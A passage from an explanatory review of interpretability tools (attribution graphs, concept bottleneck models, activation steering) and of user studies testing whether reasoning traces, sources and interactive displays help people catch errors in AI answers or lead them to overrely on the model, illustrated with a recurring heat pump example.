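A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not how the model used it. An attribution graph is meant to trace an output back through the internal features that contributed to it. To build one, researchers train a second network that expresses the activations as features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a place or a sound. In the graph, each active feature is a point, and arrows show how strongly that feature affects others or the next token.

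Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the biology of a large language model*. In one case, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed that features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote the first word of the second line. The "rabbit" features then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Kortukov and colleagues cite later work that found similar planning in mid-sized models.

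Nothing in the finished couplet shows that the model had considered "habit", so a reader could learn this only from the activations. But the Anthropic researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs describe a simplified replacement for the model, which may not always work the way the model does. They also don't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. A person has to interpret and group the features.

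In principle, a graph for the heat pump question could show whether the price of 0.20 came from features tied to the old web page or from a general association with electricity prices. Karny and colleagues note that existing tools for viewing features and tracing their connections are mainly for researchers. Only Anthropic can apply these tools to Claude's activations.

### Models with named concepts

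A concept bottleneck model is trained with labeled concepts, unlike the models discussed so far, whose concepts have to be found after training. It first converts the input into a set of named concepts, and then calculates its output from them. A user can see and change how strongly each concept is active.

Suppose such a model recommends a heat pump whenever this score is above zero:

score = 2 × savings − 3 × upfront cost

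If "savings" is active at 0.9 and "upfront cost" at 0.5, the score is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, and the model recommends the pump. A user who knows the savings aren't real can set "savings" to 0. The score then falls to −1.5, and the model no longer recommends the pump. This edit has to affect the result, whereas an edit to a reasoning trace may not.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models, both to write and to classify text. Writing is much harder because no list of concepts covers everything a sentence might need. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), which treats proteins as sequences of tokens, therefore adds an unnamed part alongside the named concepts. It reports performance comparable to that of ordinary protein models. But a model could also pass information about savings through the unnamed part, which weakens the guarantee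 in the heat pump example.

Building these models has other drawbacks. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that they often need training data with labeled concepts, that someone has to choose the concepts, and that concepts chosen for one task may be useless for another. A company would also have to change the structure of a model that its products already depend on. *Concept Layers* proposes adding concepts to an existing model instead. A chat product that answers questions on subjects from heating to poetry would need a very long list of concepts, and most users would have trouble finding the one they wanted to adjust.

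### Compared with prompting

A user who dislikes an answer's tone can ask for a different tone. Heyman and Vandeputte tried to close the gap between prompting and activation steering by studying what a successful prompt does to the activations. They found that such a prompt affects some tokens much more than others, whereas most steering methods apply the same strength to every token. Their method estimates a strength for each token. It compared favorably with prompting on AxBench, a benchmark for steering toward particular concepts, and on changing a model's persona. Prompting remained better on the more complex instructions in IFEval.

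This suggests that steering can work well for one broad quality that varies by degree, such as warmth or flattery. It is probably less suited to an instruction such as "use 0.30 per kWh and show the gas cost separately", which combines several exact requirements that are hard to express as a single direction.

Steering can also help people who don't know what to ask for. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that generates several versions of a text and finds the directions in which their activations differ most. Another model names these directions, and the tool shows up to three of them as sliders. Sixteen people tried the tool and a version with only prompts. The sliders reduced mental demand, effort and frustration, but people felt about equally successful with both versions. Fifteen indicated that they wouldn't have thought to ask for these changes in a prompt.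 However, each slider adjustment took about 15 seconds on average. The sliders also controlled style, so they wouldn't help anyone find a factual error such as a wrong electricity price.

The strongest argument for giving users access to a model's internal state is that it can reveal assumptions the text doesn't mention. Users can't correct a model's guess about their income if they don't know it has made one. People using commercial products can still test for an assumption they suspect by comparing the recommendations they get in new conversations when they mention a low income, a high income or neither.

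## Whether users catch errors with these tools

Displays of a model's reasoning, sources and assumptions are meant to help people judge its answers. Studies of these displays often don't separate four outcomes. A user looking at the heat pump calculation may feel in control of it, understand that the saving depends on the price of electricity, notice that 0.20 is wrong, or decide against a pump that would lose 300 a year. None of these guarantees the next. People felt more in control with Hippo, but its test couldn't show whether they found mistakes. People rated Schröppel's labeled steps as more useful but were no better at finding errors with them.

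### Understanding a trace

Felder presents ReTrace, a display tool meant mainly to help people understand a trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorts the steps of a DeepSeek-R1 trace into four phases (defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer) and summarizes each one. One layout shows the phases as blocks that open to reveal the original steps. The other is a timeline on which longer phases take up more space. Eighteen people used both layouts and the raw text, with a different problem each time.

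Participants' summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either layout and 1.0 with the raw text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". When they estimated how much of the trace consisted of checking, their median error was 0.3 percentage points with the layouts and 14.6 with the raw text, but both layouts displayed that share, so people only had to read it off. The block layout significantly reduced perceived workload, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of the layouts to the raw text.

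The layouts didn't help people judge the model's answer either. Seventeen people judged it correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline, but the problems were easy, which left almost no room for improvement. The layouts also didn't save a significant amount of time or lead more people to report redundant steps. When asked where the model became confident of its answer, 13 people chose the right step with the blocks, 11 with the raw text and 8 with the timeline. Four people using the layouts chose a much earlier step, in the first-solution phase. Their choice may have been reasonable, since models often settle on an answer well before they stop checking it.

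### Finding planted errors

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format of an explanation helps people find errors. The study presented the same solutions to grade-school math problems in four formats. The first was plain text. The second was interactive text that showed one step at a time and gave each quantity its own color. The third turned each step into a line of simple code and tracked the variables. The fourth was a graph that showed quantities as points connected by operations, so in the heat pump calculation, lines from 4,000 kWh and 0.20 would lead to 800.

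The analysis covers 125 undergraduates, each of whom used one format. They checked ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, and named the faulty step if they thought there was one.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
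| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Users judged solutions and located errors significantly better with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. Accuracy in judging solutions didn't differ significantly among the interactive formats, and no difference in time between pairs of formats was significant. The paper prints the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, so at least some of these figures are probably misprints.

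The accuracy scores are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. The interactive formats might have raised scores only by making people more suspicious. The results for locating the error are better evidence because people had to choose among four to seven steps in each solution. However, the graph itself may not have caused the improvement, because all the interactive formats also kept the question in view beside the explanation, summarized the key figures and used consistent colors. The plain text had none of these features.

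A second experiment favored plain text. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in mathematics, factual research and logic using six styles of reasoning. Fifty people then looked for planted errors. The table shows three of the styles.

| Style of reasoning | Error located | False alarms on correct traces | Preferred overall |
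|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

People most often named the series of smaller problems as the best style for locating errors. It was the second best of the six, but it caused the most false alarms. People's understanding was limited in every style. They agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer, with agreement scores between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

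Each person judged only one trace in each style, so a 13-point difference in false alarms could come from a few answers. Everyone also saw the same problem in all six styles and could use one trace to check another. The researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the styles, which makes the comparison uneven.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps the same and changed how they were displayed, while Lim and colleagues changed the reasoning text itself. Adding links and colors to a short calculation may help users catch errors even if asking the model for a more elaborate argument doesn't.

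### Why explanations can make matters worse

Overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, was a problem before chatbots became popular. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They received advice from a model about as accurate as they were. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%.

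Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people less accurate when the model was wrong. Explaining the two most likely answers whenever the model was unsure didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with text from language models. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The table shows how often they submitted the chatbot's answer as their own.

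| What the chatbot provided | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The wrong answers were especially tempting because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped whether the answer was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, people did best with sources and no explanation, but only 31.8% got the question right.

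Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the chatbot was wrong and provided sources, people were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked on one and 24.2% if they didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. This result is tentative because only three explanations contained contradictions, and they belonged to different questions. Noticing contradictions wouldn't help much with the heat pump, because a calculation based on 0.20 is consistent.

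An explanation might persuade people for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Kim and colleagues suggest that people often judge an explanation by its fluency or apparent expertise instead of working through it, and may trust a system more just because it gives an explanation. People also tend to prefer long, detailed answers, and companies train models on such preferences. Decoration may matter too. *Watching AI Think* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a brain icon, together with statements such as "I believe that the user stated...", made people more likely to feel that a chatbot had behaved as expected.

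Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that a reasoning trace makes a model seem able to think. People don't defer to everyone who can think, so to defer to the model they must also believe it knows more than they do. The paper recommends discouraging people from asking models to explain their answers to users. It is a conceptual paper with no experiment, and the recommendation seems too broad, because explanations have improved people's decisions in some tests.

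### Decisions made with visible reasoning

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen to be too hard for most of them. Each of the five groups had 25 people. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

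| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the table, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was the same as with two-sided arguments. These results don't support the abstract's claim that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's ability to tell the difference. Overreliance was lowest with two-sided arguments, but with about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, the seven-point drop could be chance.

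People judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful for understanding how the model reached them. In those cases, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing trace may have helped by making people doubt the answer.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favor of explanations. Eighty people answered LSAT questions with advice from GPT-5, which was right on six questions out of ten. They were 48.5% accurate with only the model's answer, 55.5% with explanations an expert wrote for the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, and 72.5% with GPT-5's own explanations. GPT-5's explanations led people to accept more of its right answers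 and correct more of its wrong ones, but people still failed to correct more than half of the errors.

The same paper reports a different result for visual puzzles. Twenty-seven people first answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or an image highlighting the parts that had influenced the model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. After the explanation, it was 48.8%, but their confidence increased. The results may differ because an LSAT question contains the text people need to check a written argument, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture.

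An experiment on hiring may be the most relevant to the heat pump user. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people choose job candidates with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, which they knew the model didn't have. The heat pump user is in a similar position, with a bill that the model wasn't given.

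People with this extra information agreed with the model 77.3% of the time when its reasoning was hidden, 81.3% when they saw a short version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. The extra information improved their accuracy by 18.2 points with the reasoning hidden, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Part of this difference arose because visible reasoning slightly improved decisions in the first half, which left less to gain. The participants also couldn't tell the model what they knew, whereas the heat pump user can type in the price.

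None of these studies measured all four outcomes. The second column of the table below includes confidence, trust and preference because few studies had questions specifically about control.

| Study | Feeling in control, or a similar rating | Understanding the trace | Finding errors | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dilemmas with Hippo | Yes | Ratings only | No | Ratings only |
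| Phase layouts of a trace | Yes | Yes | No | Judging the answer |
| Four formats for school mathematics | Yes | Ratings only | Yes | No |
| Six styles of reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Factual questions with sources | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Entrance exam problems | Yes | Ratings only | No | Judging the answer |
| LSAT questions and visual puzzles | Yes | Ratings only | No | Yes |
| Hiring | No | No | No | Yes |

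Of the tools in earlier sections, the Harvard dashboard was tested mainly on users' opinions of it, and Criticality mainly on the quality of users' written rationales. People's opinions of a model don't always match how they use it. In a test of *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that shows the claims and evidence behind answers about research papers, people reported significantly less trust in the model but didn't rely on it significantly less.

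### Reading time, expertise and forced pauses

Checking takes time, and most displays haven't clearly reduced that time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who clicked on a source spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question, while those who had sources but didn't click spent 1.08 minutes. The extra time may be worthwhile when someone is deciding whether to buy an expensive heat pump, but not for every casual question.

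A trace may distract people who can already check an answer and help those who can't. In the entrance exam study, Palod and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with each problem. Those who said they knew the answer immediately judged the model's answer correctly 80.0% of the time without an explanation and 63.6% with the full trace. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem were correct 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 58.9% with the trace. Few participants knew any answers immediately, so the first comparison is weak.

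Some designers try to prevent overreliance by making people stop and think. In the hiring experiment, all participants had to make their own decision before seeing the model's advice, and the buttons stayed disabled for five seconds. Visible reasoning still increased agreement with the model. These measures may have reduced the effect somewhat, but the experiment had no group without them for comparison.

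What people are asked to reflect on during a pause seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people reflect on an AI system's plan. After statistical adjustment, people correctly judged whether the output contained errors 52% of the time with no prompt, 58% with a "what if" prompt, 33% with a prompt about assumptions and 42% with both. A general request to reflect can therefore make people's judgments less accurate. For the heat pump, asking the user to enter the price from the bill would probably work better than a delay, because it gives them a figure to compare with 0.20.

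### From school arithmetic to expert work

Zhou and colleagues expect their interface designs to carry over to tasks such as checking spreadsheets and medical diagnoses. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because the undergraduates could have solved the problems themselves, and the questions contained the facts they needed. In the heat pump example, even a perfect graph would show 0.20 leading to a saving of 100 and would not reveal that the household pays 0.30.

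The solutions with planted errors were also short, at four to seven steps, while a reasoning trace can have hundreds. A graph of that many steps would be hard to read, and a model would have to draw the links, which models do unreliably.

Errors are also much rarer in ordinary use than in an experiment where nine solutions out of ten are wrong. Suppose a person catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the person will reject 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only about 30% of the rejections will be justified. People who keep finding that the answers they rejected were right may stop checking.

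The entrance exam study is closer to expert work, because most participants couldn't solve the problems. Accuracy ranged from 53.8% to 60.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. For people who can't check the content themselves, a better display may therefore make only a small difference. Experts might do better, or they might trust a model more when it uses the language of their field, as Chen and colleagues point out. Newer models have also overtaken the ones used in these experiments, which included DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. If newer models make fewer and less obvious mistakes, people may find those mistakes harder to catch.

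Conklin and North plan a test that would answer some of these questions. They intend to compare ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning and their own workspace, using matched conversations with good and bad advice. They will measure whether people can trace how one claim depends on another, and separately how often they accept bad advice and reject good advice. They also propose comparing two versions that both let people edit the reasoning and use the same model and source documents. But the participants would be general chatbot users working on short, well-defined tasks, so the study would not show how well experts can check hundreds of steps in their own field.
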